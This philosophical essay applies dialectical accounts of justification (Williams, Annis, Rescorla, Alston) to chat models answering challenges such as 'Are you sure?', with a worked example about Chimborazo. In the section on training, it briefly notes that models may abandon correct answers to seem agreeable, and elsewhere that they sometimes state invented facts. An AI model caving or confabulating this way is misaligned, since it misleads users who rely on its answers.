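# Dialectical accounts of justification and language models that answer challenges

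## What it is to answer a challenge, and what a language model does when challenged

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, asks what makes a belief justified. Someone who expects rain because the forecast calls for it has a justified belief, while someone who expects it on a hunch does not, even if it rains. A dialectical account of justification explains the difference by saying that to be justified is to succeed, or be able to succeed, in an exchange of challenges and replies. Philosophers developed such accounts with human speakers in mind, but large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now take part in the same kind of exchange and keep producing reasons for as long as a user asks for them. Whether this makes their claims justified depends on the details of each account and on what such a program does with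 a challenge.

### Being justified and justifying

The justification at issue here is epistemic. A belief might make its holder happier or help her meet her moral obligations, and Hasan, in *The Structure of Justification*, grants that this may give her a reason to acquire it. But that reason is practical or moral, because it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Howard-Snyder (2012), in *Foundationalism*, describes epistemic justification as a positive status that a belief has when someone holds it in a way that gives it a good chance of being true. Theories of justification differ on what that way is. Most also give a role to the basing relation, which connects a belief to the reasons for which someone actually holds it. For example, a juror who has excellent evidence of guilt but convicts because of the defendant's face has good reasons for her belief but does not base it on them.

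Howard-Snyder then distinguishes being justified, which is a property of a belief, from justifying a belief, which is something a person does. The word "justify" tends to blur the two. He draws an analogy with a parent who is challenged over how he raised his children. The parent defends his conduct by showing how it was justified, but it was already justified before anyone asked. Howard-Snyder thinks the same is true of beliefs. Young children have many justified beliefs but lack the skill to argue for them, and an adult who is too shy or shocked to speak is still justified in what she believes.

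The same ambiguity affects assertions. Bronner (2013) notes in *Assertions Only?* that to "justify an assertion" can mean to make it proper to assert something, as knowing it perhaps does, or to defend the assertion after making it. Dialectical accounts allow that the state of being justified differs from the activity of justifying, but they explain the state by the activity, or by the ability to carry it out. Howard-Snyder rejects this explanation.

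### Three kinds of challenge

Bronner suggests that defending an assertion means giving the other person a reason to believe it. What will serve as a reason depends on what that person has said.

A *bare challenge* is a demand for reasons that gives no reason to doubt the claim, such as "Are you sure?" or "Why think that's true?" The abstract of Rescorla's *Epistemic and dialectical regress* (2009) uses the phrase "mere requests for justification". A bare challenge contains nothing to rebut, so the defender can only offer support. In *Justification, Justifying, and Leite's Localism*, Perrine observes that a speaker who states the population of Toronto can expect to be asked "How do you know?", but that the same question would be bizarre in most conversations if she had said that she remembered having hash browns for breakfast. Some philosophers take such cases to show that many claims have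 a default entitlement, meaning that people may hold and use them without defence until someone makes a proper challenge.

A *motivated challenge* offers a reason to doubt the claim or asserts something incompatible with it. New support for the claim may not be enough to answer such a challenge. If the challenger gives a reason for doubt, the defender has to show that the reason is false or that it does not count against the claim. A defender who can do neither should probably give the claim up.

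Someone who makes a *relevance challenge* accepts the defender's stated reason but asks why it supports the claim. Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* show how this differs from challenging the reason itself. In the first, someone says that Fred will die soon because he has an untreatable cancer, then admits that the cancer is only a hunch. The defence fails because nothing supports the reason. In the second, someone says that Fred will die soon because the "lifeline" on his palm is short. Even if everyone agrees that the line is short, the speaker has no ground for connecting palm lines with length of life. A relevance challenge can come with a reason for doubt ("doctors have found no such connection") or without one ("what does his palm have to do with it?").

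The encyclopedia draws from these cases the principle that a person is justified in believing P on the basis of E only if she is justified in believing E and in believing that E makes P probable. The second requirement is controversial. Its critics say that people look for support for the connection between E and P only when someone challenges them, because they are then trying to show that their belief is justified, which is a further task. This objection uses the distinction between the state of being justified and the activity of showing that one is justified. A speaker may need more to answer a relevance challenge than she needs to be justified.

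### The regress of reasons

Any reason a defender gives can also be challenged. In Bronner's opening dialogue, Abe remarks that it looks like rain tomorrow, and Bea asks why he thinks that's true. Abe replies that the weatherman said so, and Bea asks the same question. Abe says he saw the weatherman say it on television, and she asks again. Bea is what Perrine calls a persistent interlocutor, someone who meets every reason with another bare challenge.

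A defence against such a questioner must either go on without end, return to something the defender has already used, or stop at an assumption for which the defender gives no evidence. Zalabardo (2006), in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, traces this trilemma to the ancient sceptics. The three outcomes match three of the "Five Modes" that Sextus Empiricus recorded and that Diogenes Laertius credited to the school of Agrippa. Zalabardo also asks why, if every defence does go one of these ways, that should damage the standing of anyone's beliefs.

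It does so only with the help of further premises, which he spells out. First, a belief has warrant (his term for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge) only if the believer has adequate evidence for it. Second, adequate evidence always consists of other warranted beliefs, whose truth the believer regards as making this one likely. Third, a chain of evidence that circles back on itself confers no warrant. Together these entail that a person with finitely many beliefs has no warranted belief at all. Anyone who wants to avoid that result has to give something up, and the main theories of justification differ over what:

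- Coherentists give up the third premise and let beliefs support one another as parts of a web.
- Many foundationalists give up the second, since they think that experience, for instance, can be evidence without being a further belief.
- Externalists give up the first. On the best-known version, a belief that comes from a reliable process such as good eyesight can have warrant even if the believer has no evidence that the process is reliable.
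- Infinitists keep all three and deny that an endless chain is out of reach, because the reasons need only be available to the believer, who need not have run through them.

Hasan's version of the argument concerns beliefs rather than conversations, and it has four outcomes where the sceptics' version had three. A chain of reasons may stop at an unjustified belief, or at one that is justified without help from other beliefs, as the belief that one has a headache might be. An unjustified belief cannot support others. If it could, a tall man who believed without justification that aliens have abducted every human over six feet would be justified in inferring that they have abducted him. Foundationalists hope that chains of reasons stop in the second way. In conversation the two kinds of stop can look the same, since in both cases the speaker has no more reasons to give. Running out of reasons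 therefore does not settle whether the belief is justified, unless a dialectical account of justification is right.

Relevance challenges make the regress worse. If each step from a reason to a conclusion also needs a defence, and that defence contains steps of its own, then according to the encyclopedia the defender faces infinitely many chains, each infinitely long. Bronner finds a way to end the simpler regress, but not this one. A man who has said that his pocket watch is broken can answer "Why think that's true?" by holding up the smashed watch. He has given a reason without making another assertion, and since a watch can't be true or false, nobody can ask why it is true. But one can still ask why it is relevant. A language model that replies only in text can't end even the simpler regress this way, at least for claims about the physical world, because describing a watch means making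 another assertion.

### What happens when a user challenges a chat model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one). Software builds the reply by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the network again.

When a user responds to a model's claim with "Are you sure?", the chat software sends the network the conversation so far: the developer's standing instructions, the user's first question, the model's first answer and the challenge. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, which means that the developer sends the full history every time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise describes each request for text as independent and stateless. Both companies will also store a conversation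 so that developers don't have to resend it, but this mainly changes who keeps the transcript. The earlier turns still go in as input, and OpenAI charges for them again at each step of a stored chain. The context window limits how many tokens one request can hold.

A language model answers a challenge by running the network again over a transcript, which may lack the reasoning that led to the original claim. Many current models generate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* illustrates the standard case, in which the visible messages carry over to the next turn but the reasoning is dropped. Some newer models can keep it, and Anthropic's models also differ in whether earlier reasoning stays in view. When it is gone, a user who asks how the model reached its answer will get a new justification, which may not match the original reasoning.

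The model may not have produced the claim being challenged. According to Anthropic's guide, developers may write earlier "assistant" messages themselves. A developer could write a claim about mountains, label it as the model's previous turn and add "Are you sure?", and the model would then generate a reply.

Training determines which replies are likely. Developers first train a network to predict a huge amount of text, then train it further on conversations and on judgements of its replies. If the second stage favoured keeping to a correct answer and explaining it, the model is likely to do so when asked "Are you sure?" If it favoured agreeableness, the model is likely to apologise and change its answer, whether or not the first answer was right. The challenge itself normally leaves the network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, unchanged. It affects the reply only as part of the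 input. A new conversation does not include the old one by default, but a memory feature can save material from past conversations and add some of it to the input of later ones.

### The Chimborazo example

A user asks a chat model which summit is farthest from the centre of the Earth. The model answers that it is Chimborazo, a volcano in Ecuador, at about 6,384 km, compared with 6,382 km for Everest.

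The answer is correct. In 2016 a French and Ecuadorian team surveyed Chimborazo from its summit, which the Observatoire de la Côte d'Azur reports is 6,384,415.98 m from the Earth's centre. Universe Today's *What is the Highest Place on Earth?* puts Everest at 6,382.3 km, about 2.1 km less. The user, who may know none of this, sends four challenges in a row.

The first is "Are you sure?", a bare challenge. A good answer is yes, followed by the support the user asked for. It states the two distances more exactly and adds that the survey measured the position of Chimborazo's summit to the centimetre, so no plausible measurement error could reverse a difference of two kilometres. It does not withdraw the claim, because the user has given no reason to do so.

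Next the user objects: "Everest is 8,849 m high and Chimborazo only 6,263 m." This is a motivated challenge, and its figures are right. *China, Nepal say Everest a bit higher than past measurements* (Gurubacharya, 2020) reports that the two countries agreed on 8,848.86 m for Everest. The 2016 survey found 6,263.47 m for Chimborazo. A good answer accepts both figures and explains that they are heights above sea level. They would decide the question if the Earth were a perfect sphere, but it bulges at the equator, so sea level is farther from the centre there. Chimborazo is less than two degrees from the equator, while Everest is about 28 degrees north of it. *What is the highest point on Earth as measured from Earth's center?*, a page from NOAA, the United States ocean and weather agency, gives the same explanation.

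The user now asks, "How do you know the Earth bulges?" This is another bare challenge, aimed at the reason rather than the original claim. A good answer cites measurement. French scholars once held that the Earth was stretched at the poles, while Newton's theory implied that a spinning Earth would be flattened there. According to NOAA's *The History of Geodesy*, the Academy of Sciences in Paris sent one expedition to what is now Ecuador and another to the border of Sweden and Finland to compare how sharply the ground curves from north to south. The results proved Newton right, and satellites have since measured the Earth's shape precisely.

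The last question, "Why does the bulge matter?", is a relevance challenge. The user no longer disputes the bulge but wants to know what it has to do with mountains. A good answer includes the arithmetic. A summit's distance from the Earth's centre is roughly the distance from the centre to sea level at that place plus the mountain's height. Subtracting each mountain's height from its total puts sea level about 6,378.2 km from the centre at Chimborazo and 6,373.5 km at Everest, a difference of about 4.7 km. Everest is only about 2.6 km taller, so Chimborazo's summit is still 2.1 km farther from the centre.

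A persistent interlocutor could then ask why anyone should trust the surveyors' instruments, and why anyone should trust the answer to that. The model could keep replying, but eventually it would repeat itself or stop at reports of other people's measurements. A geography teacher would end up in much the same place, and most people would still say that her belief about Chimborazo is justified. They would also assume, without being told, that she believes what she says and will stand by it tomorrow. If the model's answers are all as good as hers, is the claim justified for the model too, or does that depend on what kind of defender it is?

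## The view that claims stand until someone gives a reason to doubt them

The regress of reasons starts only if a speaker owes an answer to every challenge, even one that gives no reason for doubt. The philosopher Michael Williams denies that speakers owe this. On his view, people may believe and assert things without defending them first, and they owe a defence only when there is some reason for doubt. He calls this the default and challenge conception of justification, and he took its structure from Robert Brandom. It seems to suit language models, because a model asked only "Are you sure?" would owe the user nothing, but it is harder to say whether a model has the same default entitlement as a person.

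### What the sceptic takes for granted

Williams aims his argument at the ancient sceptics' trilemma. Williams (2015), in *The Agrippan Problem, Then and Now*, separates this problem from the "Cartesian" one, which depends on hypotheses of wholesale deception. The trilemma shows that nobody can give reasons for everything she believes. It does not follow that none of her beliefs is justified. In *Problems of Knowledge* (2001) Williams argues that the sceptic reaches that conclusion only by assuming a "prior grounding" conception of justification. Cíntora and Ornelas (2013), in *Trading one Kind of Dogmatism for Another*, quote its four parts, which come to this:

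- A person has to earn justification by responsible conduct.
- Believing something on less than adequate grounds is never responsible.
- Grounds are evidence, meaning propositions that count in favour of the belief.
- The believer must possess this evidence and use it properly. It is not enough that the evidence exists.

Anyone who accepts all four needs evidence before she believes anything, which starts the regress. "How do you know?" is then always a fair question, because she should already have the evidence to answer it.

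Williams objects to the view that a claimant must always cite evidence when asked, while a challenger may always ask for it without saying anything that might be wrong. He prefers to treat claimants as a court treats defendants, who are presumed innocent until the accuser proves guilt. On his view, a person is entitled to what she believes or asserts unless there is a "defeater", a reason to think that she is not. A defeater may be evidence that the claim is false or grounds for suspecting that she reached it in an unreliable or irresponsible way.

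So Williams leaves every default claim open to criticism, but critics must give reasons too. Ziobrowski (2018) explains in *Struktury uzasadniania*, a Polish study of theories about the structure of justification, that someone asked "How do you know?" may ask in return what mistake the questioner thinks she has made. She can ignore him and keep her entitlement if he gives no reason, but if he gives one, she has to rebut it or lose the entitlement.

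Williams supports this picture mainly by appealing to everyday practice, in which people seldom demand reasons without some motive. He adds that even if both conceptions fitted practice equally well, the default conception would still be better, because it avoids a paradox in which our ordinary standards condemn our ordinary beliefs. Cíntora and Ornelas reply that everyday practice already takes common sense for granted, so appealing to it begs the question against the sceptic. But Williams aims only to show that the trilemma, which seems to need no theory at all, depends on a theory of justification that one can decline. Begging the question would be a serious fault if he were trying to refute the sceptic from premises the sceptic accepts.

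Cíntora and Ornelas trace this view to the ancient philosopher Carneades and especially to J. L. Austin. Ludwig Wittgenstein is also a forerunner. Williams (2004), in *Knowledge, Reflection and Sceptical Hypotheses*, quotes Wittgenstein's remark that we check the story of Napoleon, but not whether all the reports about him rest on forgery or deceived senses. Testing one thing requires leaving others unquestioned, as a door turns only if its hinges stay put. Williams takes this to be a point about what inquiry is, not about a shortage of time, since a historian who doubted every document at once would no longer be doing history.

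### Which doubts call for an answer

Williams's 2004 paper describes a traveller who must not miss an appointment and asks a friend whether he knows when the last suitable train leaves. The friend says he does. The traveller wants reassurance and asks how he knows, and the friend offers the timetable he has just consulted. It is last year's edition, so it now seems that the friend may not know.

Three things make this doubt worth answering. The old date is what Williams calls a red flag, a specific sign of a specific error. The traveller also knows from background information that railways revise timetables, which makes the error a live possibility. And the stakes are high enough for a fairly small risk to matter. A red flag isn't always necessary, because even with a current timetable the traveller might reflect that track repairs sometimes delay trains, and with so much at stake that could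 be enough. But Williams finds no ordinary case in which merely thinking of a possible error obliges anyone to rule it out.

The traveller's second question is close to a bare challenge, since he has no objection to his friend's claim and only wants reassurance. Yet the answer reveals the old timetable. If the friend had relied on his default entitlement and declined to answer, the traveller would not have learned the one fact that mattered. Williams could say that the high stakes justified the question, but the case still shows that a bare challenge can be worth answering even when the speaker is entitled to ignore it. This is especially true when the person asking can't see where the claim came from, as is usually the case for someone using a chat model.

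### Responsibility and reliability

According to Ziobrowski, Williams holds that knowledge requires a true belief that meets two further conditions. The believer must hold it responsibly, which involves taking account of the relevant evidence, checking how far she can trust her reasons and answering proper challenges. The belief must also have adequate grounds, meaning that something, typically a reliable process, in fact makes it likely to be true. She need not know that the process is reliable.

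A careful person with misleading evidence believes responsibly but on bad grounds. Someone who gets a belief from a reliable procedure that she does not trust has good grounds but is not being responsible. On the prior grounding conception, nobody is responsible until she can cite adequate evidence, so responsibility requires good grounds. Williams separates the two. On his view, a speaker who claims to know something implies that she reached it by a reliable method, but not that she has already checked the method. She has to show that it is reliable only if someone gives her a reason to think otherwise.

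Default entitlement concerns the believer's conduct, and answering challenges successfully can't meet the other requirements for knowledge. A language model might rebut every objection to a claim produced by a process that usually yields falsehoods. On Williams's account, it still would not know that the claim is true.

### Annis and the people who object

More than twenty years before *Problems of Knowledge*, David Annis's *A Contextualist Theory of Epistemic Justification* (1978) made justification depend on objections that real people raise. Annis imagines asking Jones, who has no medical training, whether a virus causes polio. Jones says he remembers the newspaper reporting that Jonas Salk, who developed the first successful polio vaccine, said so. That answer is good enough from Jones, but if a candidate in a medical examination gave it, the examiners would think him badly prepared.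 In Annis's terms, a person may be justified in a belief relative to one "issue-context" but not relative to another.

The test starts with an issue and a context, which fix how much understanding the believer needs and who is qualified to object. As Ziobrowski sets it out, the believer must be able to meet objections that he is not in a position to know the claim, or that the claim is false. The objections have to draw on evidence available at the time and express real doubts, so an error that the objector himself thinks very unlikely does not count. The believer may answer an objection directly or show that it fails these conditions. If the qualified objectors have no objection, the belief is "contextually basic" and needs no defence.

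Annis also requires the objectors to be critical truth seekers, people who want to have true beliefs and avoid false ones. Ziobrowski's statement of the test includes no matching condition on the believer. The believer must hold the belief, because the test applies to beliefs, and he must answer by the standards of his community, but he could pass while caring only about winning. Annis does not require him to be a sincere defender, in the sense of someone who not only believes the claim but also offers what he takes to be good reasons for it.

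The person questioning a chat model may not be one of Annis's objectors, who have real doubts, know the subject and are trying to find out the truth. A user may ask "Are you sure?" without any real doubt, out of habit or to see whether the model will back down. Another user may have a real doubt but know nothing about the subject. A model that satisfies either of them has not shown that it could satisfy Annis's objectors.

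### Eight kinds of claim that may need no defence

Rescorla's *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (2009) names Williams, Brandom, Jonathan Adler and Adam Leite as dialectical foundationalists, who hold that some assertions need no defence against bare challenges. Rescorla favours dialectical egalitarianism, the view that every assertion, once challenged, must be defended or withdrawn. He distinguishes eight kinds of claim that foundationalists might exempt from this requirement. The table gives an example of each and shows whether a model that handles only text could make such a claim.

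| Kind of claim | Example | Can a text-only model make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Report of one's own state of mind | "I feel cheerful." | It can produce the sentence, but whether this reports anything is in dispute |
| Report of what one perceives | "I can see a boat." | No |
| Report about one's own past | "I have never visited Peru." | Only by inference, or from the record of the conversation |
| Report of one's immediate surroundings | "That chair is wet." | No, except about the text in front of it |
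| Basic knowledge in one's own community | "The shops here shut on Sundays." | Yes, if it counts as speaking from within the community |
| Basic knowledge in every community | "Fire burns." | Yes |
| Basic conceptual truth | "All spaniels are dogs." | Yes |
| Basic truth of logic or mathematics | "2 + 2 = 4." | Yes |

The list does not fit Williams's view well. He denies that a claim's content gives it a fixed standing, so he would say that even "I have two hands" can need defending in some contexts. Cíntora and Ornelas object that if perceptual and memory beliefs have default entitlement in every context, they form the sort of privileged class he rejects. The list is still a good guide to where people usually stop defending their claims.

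Many of the claims that stand by default come from perception and memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* gives as examples the beliefs that there is a bright screen ahead and that one ate breakfast this morning. Requiring the believer to be able to defend these by argument seems too demanding. A text-only model cannot see a screen. It can correctly say that it has never visited Peru, but it has no memory of where it has been, so it would have to infer this from the fact that it is a language model.

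A model's reports about its own past need particular care. Jones could end his defence by saying that he remembered the newspaper. A model that said "I remember reading the survey" would be claiming to recall an event, but it normally has no record of which documents shaped its weights. It can report what it said earlier in the conversation, but only by relying on a transcript that it may not have written entirely itself. Reports of feelings or confidence raise a different problem. People usually accept "I feel cheerful" without challenge because the speaker is better placed than they are to know. Engineers who can inspect a model's internal computations may be better placed to assess such a report than anyone who reads what the model says about itself.

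The transcript gives a model one place of its own to end a defence. It can say "your last message gives Everest's height as 8,849 m", and the user can scroll up and check. When it defends a claim about the physical world, though, it has to stop at the statement that published surveys give a certain figure. A surveyor can instead stop at what she read on her instrument, and the geography teacher at the atlas she remembers opening.

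Most people have forgotten where they learned that Paris is the capital of France, and nobody thinks the belief is less justified as a result. If people are entitled to rely on facts they simply recall, it seems reasonable to treat a model's recall of facts from training the same way, as long as it is reliable enough. The model may not need to say where it learned them.

### Whether a model has default entitlement

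Williams describes entitlement as the default status of "a person's beliefs and assertions". One argument for extending it to models does not depend on their being persons. The regress arises for any claimant whose every reason is open to a bare challenge. If a model had to secure its grounds in advance, it could never be justified in claiming anything, even that 2 + 2 = 4, and no human could meet that requirement either.

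But this shows only that some claims must stand undefended if anyone is to be justified, and it leaves open whose claims may do so. The comparison with a court helps less here, since the presumption of innocence protects people whom a wrongful conviction would harm, and it is hard to see how asking a model for evidence wrongs it. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, distinguish a requirement to possess evidence from a requirement to provide it. Providing evidence takes work, and people find the truth more efficiently if they don't demand it for what is widely accepted. Someone who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct should not normally have to prove it. A model can produce its reasons in seconds, so effort is a weaker excuse for withholding them, though reading them still takes the user's time.

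Aijaz and colleagues are stricter about the requirement to possess evidence. They think it applies unevenly only when people deliberate for some purpose beyond the truth, such as deciding what to do. On their view, a model excused from giving evidence would still need to have some.

A more specific worry is that chat models sometimes invent facts and state them as smoothly as true ones, and users know this. Like the traveller who knows about track repairs, a user has no sign that this particular answer is wrong but knows that such errors happen, and sometimes the stakes are high. "Are you sure?" gives the geography teacher nothing to rebut, but when a user asks it of a model whose figure he is about to rely on, he may be making a motivated challenge, with the unstated reason that models sometimes get such figures wrong.

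People make mistakes too, so models don't lose their default entitlement merely because they err, but how often they err matters. Cíntora and Ornelas borrow a case from the philosopher Crispin Wright in which half the volunteers in a drug trial take a pill that may invert their colour vision, and no one knows who is in which half. A volunteer who sees a red-looking wall should not conclude that it is red, although she has no evidence that her own vision is affected. Cíntora and Ornelas use the case to object that Williams does not discuss evenly balanced evidence. Williams seems to have an answer, because he counts reasons to suspect a method as defeaters, and taking part in the trial is a positive reason to suspect one's colour vision. Like the volunteer, a model that gets half its figures wrong on some obscure subject has no default entitlement there. On subjects where the model is nearly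 always right, the general fact that models make mistakes is no better a reason to doubt it than the fact that teachers make mistakes is to doubt a teacher.

Strictly speaking, a model cannot earn default entitlement by its track record, because a standing that has to be earned is not a default. Someone who trusts a model because it has scored well on geography questions has evidence for trusting it, and if he needed that evidence first, he is applying the prior grounding conception to the model as a whole. The record is evidence of reliability, which Williams treats as separate from entitlement. It also covers only a particular version of the model on a particular range of questions, so it may not apply when a developer puts a new network behind an old product name.

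People are entitled to their claims by default, before anyone checks their record. When a stranger says the station is round the corner, most people who asked her believe it. Cíntora and Ornelas observe that on Williams's conception such entitlements may be a social achievement rather than an individual one. Presumably it helps that the stranger learned to speak and judge among people who correct one another, and that she can lose their trust. A model gets part of this background from its training, but when one user exposes an error, other users normally don't hear of it, so the model keeps their trust.

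Membership in this thin sense probably lets a model assert very little without defence beyond the claims that people accept from anyone. "Fire burns" needs no defence, whatever its source. For less familiar claims, including the one about Chimborazo, the model needs a good record on similar questions. Its reports about its own states have a weaker claim to acceptance, because the community's common knowledge does not cover them and most users cannot check them.

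### When everyone agrees on something false

Suppose nobody in a community has ever thought about the Earth's shape. The claim that Everest's summit is the point on Earth farthest from its centre would meet no objection there. Annis would have to count the claim as contextually basic, even though it is false. A model trained on the community's writing would probably repeat it, and users from that community would not challenge it.

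Several critics think this is fatal to communal defaults. Cíntora and Ornelas imagine followers of Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics, dismissing every challenge to their doctrine as unreasonable. They add that moving the burden of proof to an opponent does not justify one's own claim. *OSSA Day 3*, a set of notes from an argumentation conference on the blog The Non Sequitur, reports a similar complaint by Frank Zenker. He objected to letting speakers choose reasons because a community accepts them, since an argument can win agreement and have no connection to truth. An audience member pointed out that a speaker could easily exploit such a rule by suggesting that only a bore would question his premise.

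Ziobrowski reports Annis's reply that a community's practices of justification aim at truth, so people can criticise those practices when they miss it. In Annis's example, the Kpelle of West Africa rely more on the authority of elders than his readers do, but they could question that authority if they found that it led to too many false beliefs about what they observe. Ziobrowski is not satisfied, because Annis allows objections only from members of the community, who may share the mistake.

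Williams can do better, since he lets outsiders object. Thomas Grundmann charges that Williams's view would protect people who believe in horoscopes. Ziobrowski answers that anyone may challenge the method astrologers use to reach their beliefs, and that astrologers must then show it is reliable or give up their entitlement. This answers Grundmann's charge but does not fully resolve the case of the Lysenkoists. Williams makes the relevance of an error depend partly on background information, and a group with bad enough information might dismiss a good objection without being careless. He can still say that their beliefs lack adequate grounds and so are not knowledge. The objection is right that a false belief can have default entitlement, but this would refute Williams only if he had claimed that default entitlement guarantees truth, and his separate demand for reliability suggests that he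 did not.

### Chimborazo under the default view

When the user asks "Are you sure?" about Chimborazo, Williams's rules allow the model to say yes and ask what error the user suspects. Giving the two distances is more helpful, but the model does not lose its entitlement, if it has any, by leaving them out.

The objection from the two mountains' heights is a defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is false. The claim no longer stands by default, so the model has to reply, and it points to the equatorial bulge. "How do you know the Earth bulges?" is again a bare challenge, and most people who know any geography would let the bulge stand. The last question, "Why does the bulge matter?", gives no reason for doubt either, but the model is less free to ignore it because it brought in the bulge to defeat an objection. If it can't explain how the bulge bears on the two heights, the objection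 is arguably still unanswered.

Annis would first ask what the conversation is for. In a pub quiz, it is enough that published surveys support the model's claim about Chimborazo. In an examination for surveyors, the model would have to explain how to measure a summit's distance from the Earth's centre, and the examiners would decide whether it had succeeded.

A model that gives all the right answers meets every demand that Williams and Annis make on the exchange itself. But both assume that somebody holds the belief under discussion. Williams also assumes that she trusts the way she formed it, takes evidence into account and would give the belief up if she could not answer a good objection. A text-only model without search tools can't look for new evidence when a user challenges it, so it has only the conversation and what it retained from training. If it has no beliefs, then on either account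 its replies may show that the claim about Chimborazo is defensible, but they can't justify a belief of the model's.

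## The view that every challenged claim must be defended, and that defending is not being justified

Michael Rescorla disagrees with Williams and holds that speakers must defend any assertion that is challenged, even if the challenger gives no reason to doubt it. This rule demands more of speakers than Williams's does, but failing to meet it matters less, because Rescorla denies that a belief stops being justified when its holder fails to defend it. A language model could therefore follow every rule of discussion without having any justified beliefs, and a person could have many justified beliefs while refusing to answer any challenge.

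### Defend it or withdraw it

In *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* Rescorla defends a broadly egalitarian position. The rule that a speaker must defend or withdraw a challenged claim belongs to what he calls reasoned discourse, in which people assess claims by exchanging arguments and counter-arguments. Aijaz and colleagues explain that he takes such rules to define the activity, as the rules of chess define chess. A speaker may therefore decline to argue without breaking the rules, just as someone may decline a game of chess.

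This lets Rescorla explain some cases that seem to favour default entitlement. In one, he introduces himself at a cocktail party as Michael, and a stranger demands that he justify the claim. He would refuse, and nobody would blame him. A foundationalist concludes that the claim needs no defence, but Rescorla concludes only that he has declined to start an argument about his name. In Aijaz and colleagues' version, a visitor at the door asks for Michael, the host announces this to guests he hasn't met, and Rescorla says "My name is Michael". He is now helping to settle which guest is Michael, but making him prove his name would still waste everyone's time. They think it makes little difference whether one says that he has no burden of proof or that nobody is arguing about his name.

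Rescorla's other case is the assertion "I have a physical body". He says that a person who challenges it takes on a burden of explanation. The challenger has to indicate which premises he would accept, so that the speaker has something to argue from. If the challenger refuses, the speaker is still obliged to defend her assertion. Aijaz and colleagues reply that in an ordinary conversation the speaker's obligation is so light that she can wait until the challenger explains himself, and that people who seriously debate whether they have bodies are not having an ordinary conversation.

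Williams would let a model answer "Are you sure?" by asking what error the user suspects. Rescorla would too, since the user's reply would help the model decide whether to begin with the survey of Chimborazo or with the shape of the Earth. But on Rescorla's view, once the model has entered the argument, it must still give the user some support for the claim.

### Why the regress does no harm

A speaker who follows this rule must also defend the premises of her defence, and foundationalists think that the resulting regress ruins egalitarianism. Rescorla argues in *Epistemic and dialectical regress* that the regress is harmless.

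On Rescorla's view, a speaker must defend a premise only if somebody actually challenges it. Very few people challenge everything, so most arguments reach a premise that both parties accept. They can stop there, even though another opponent might have questioned it. A speaker can't convince an opponent who accepts nothing, but Rescorla thinks this shows only that some people are beyond reasoning with. He thinks it is more dangerous to tell a questioner that certain claims are exempt from challenge, which seems dogmatic to him.

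Rescorla denies that a speaker loses her justification when she fails to convince someone. If she did, the regress would still be serious. Bronner quotes his insistence that we "sharply distinguish" holding a justified belief from justifying propositions to one another. Rescorla combines his rule for conversation with a foundationalist theory of justified belief, on which some beliefs are justified without support from others. Bronner suggests, for example, that a belief might be justified because its holder bases it on what she perceives. She can't give anyone else her perceptual state, so she might have no justification to offer a person who doubts her.

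Perrine borrows the terms "dialectical regress" and "structural regress" from Robert Audi. A dialectical regress arises when a questioner keeps asking for reasons, and a structural regress arises when beliefs depend on other beliefs. On Rescorla's view, the dialectical regress can continue for as long as the questioner likes, but the structural regress stops at basic beliefs.

Zenker objected to Rescorla that an argument can win agreement without having any connection to truth. According to The Non Sequitur, Zenker also asked why the premises accepted in one setting should count as justified rather than those accepted in another, and suspected that the answer would rely on some epistemic justification without admitting it. Rescorla has less need to do this than Zenker suggests, because he has a separate theory of justified belief. Agreement on a premise ends the argument, and whether anyone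 is justified in believing the premise is a separate question. But then we may learn very little from a well-conducted argument if both parties share a mistake.

### Justified without being able to show it

Other philosophers separated being justified from justifying well before Rescorla. Perrine names William Alston and Audi, who both warn against explaining justified belief through the activity of justifying, and finds the same advice in Roderick Chisholm's 1966 work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* also cites Audi and Ernest Sosa for the idea that knowledge that needs no supporting argument is a good way to deal with the regress. Adam Leite rejects the separation and ties being justified to being able to justify.

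Howard-Snyder gives the examples of young children and tongue-tied adults, who have justified beliefs but give no defence of them. Aijaz and colleagues describe a person who can give a defence, but one that leaves out her reason for believing. Her reason for believing that she is in pain is that it hurts, and she can't share that with a drill sergeant who doubts her. She can remind him that a girder fell on her, which is good evidence for him, but she didn't need that evidence herself. A speaker's answer to a challenge may therefore be true, relevant and convincing without being the basis of her belief.

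The separation also means that a person can know something they should not assert. Gerken (2012), in *Discursive justification and skepticism*, discusses Laurence BonJour's character Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no reasons to offer for his beliefs. Gerken argues that even if Norman knows where the president is, he is not in a position to say so, because a person who asserts something should be able to give reasons for believing it. He then suggests that this requirement may give the sceptics' trilemma some of its appeal. The available replies to the trilemma seem unsatisfactory as assertions, which would explain why people find it troubling even if it does not threaten their knowledge.

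### A challenge that nobody makes

Even if being justified does not depend on answering challenges, the two may be connected. Alston, whose explanation Smithies discusses in *Why Justification Matters*, suggested that people have a concept of justified belief because they have a practice of challenging beliefs and responding to the challenges. The concept picks out beliefs that are fit for this practice, whether or not anyone actually challenges them. In Alston's words, "A justified belief is one that could survive a critical reflection."

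A child who sees the dog in the garden may have a belief that would pass the test, even though nobody questions her and she couldn't explain why seeing is a good way to find out. Alston says explicitly that a person can be justified in a belief without justifying it, or even having the mental capacities to do so.

Smithies refines the test in three ways. The reflection must be ideal, since a muddled person might abandon a good belief or keep a bad one. It must use only the information the believer has, because otherwise the test would pass all true beliefs and no false ones. And the belief must survive on its actual basis, because someone might find a better basis while reflecting. An idealised version of the believer could carry out this reflection, so the believer herself need not be capable of it.

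The ideal is demanding. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, believed an axiom from which Bertrand Russell later derived a contradiction. Frege's belief was justified by ordinary standards, but it would not have survived ideal reflection. Smithies suggests that people who call such a belief justified mean that it comes close enough to the ideal, given the human limits that matter in the context.

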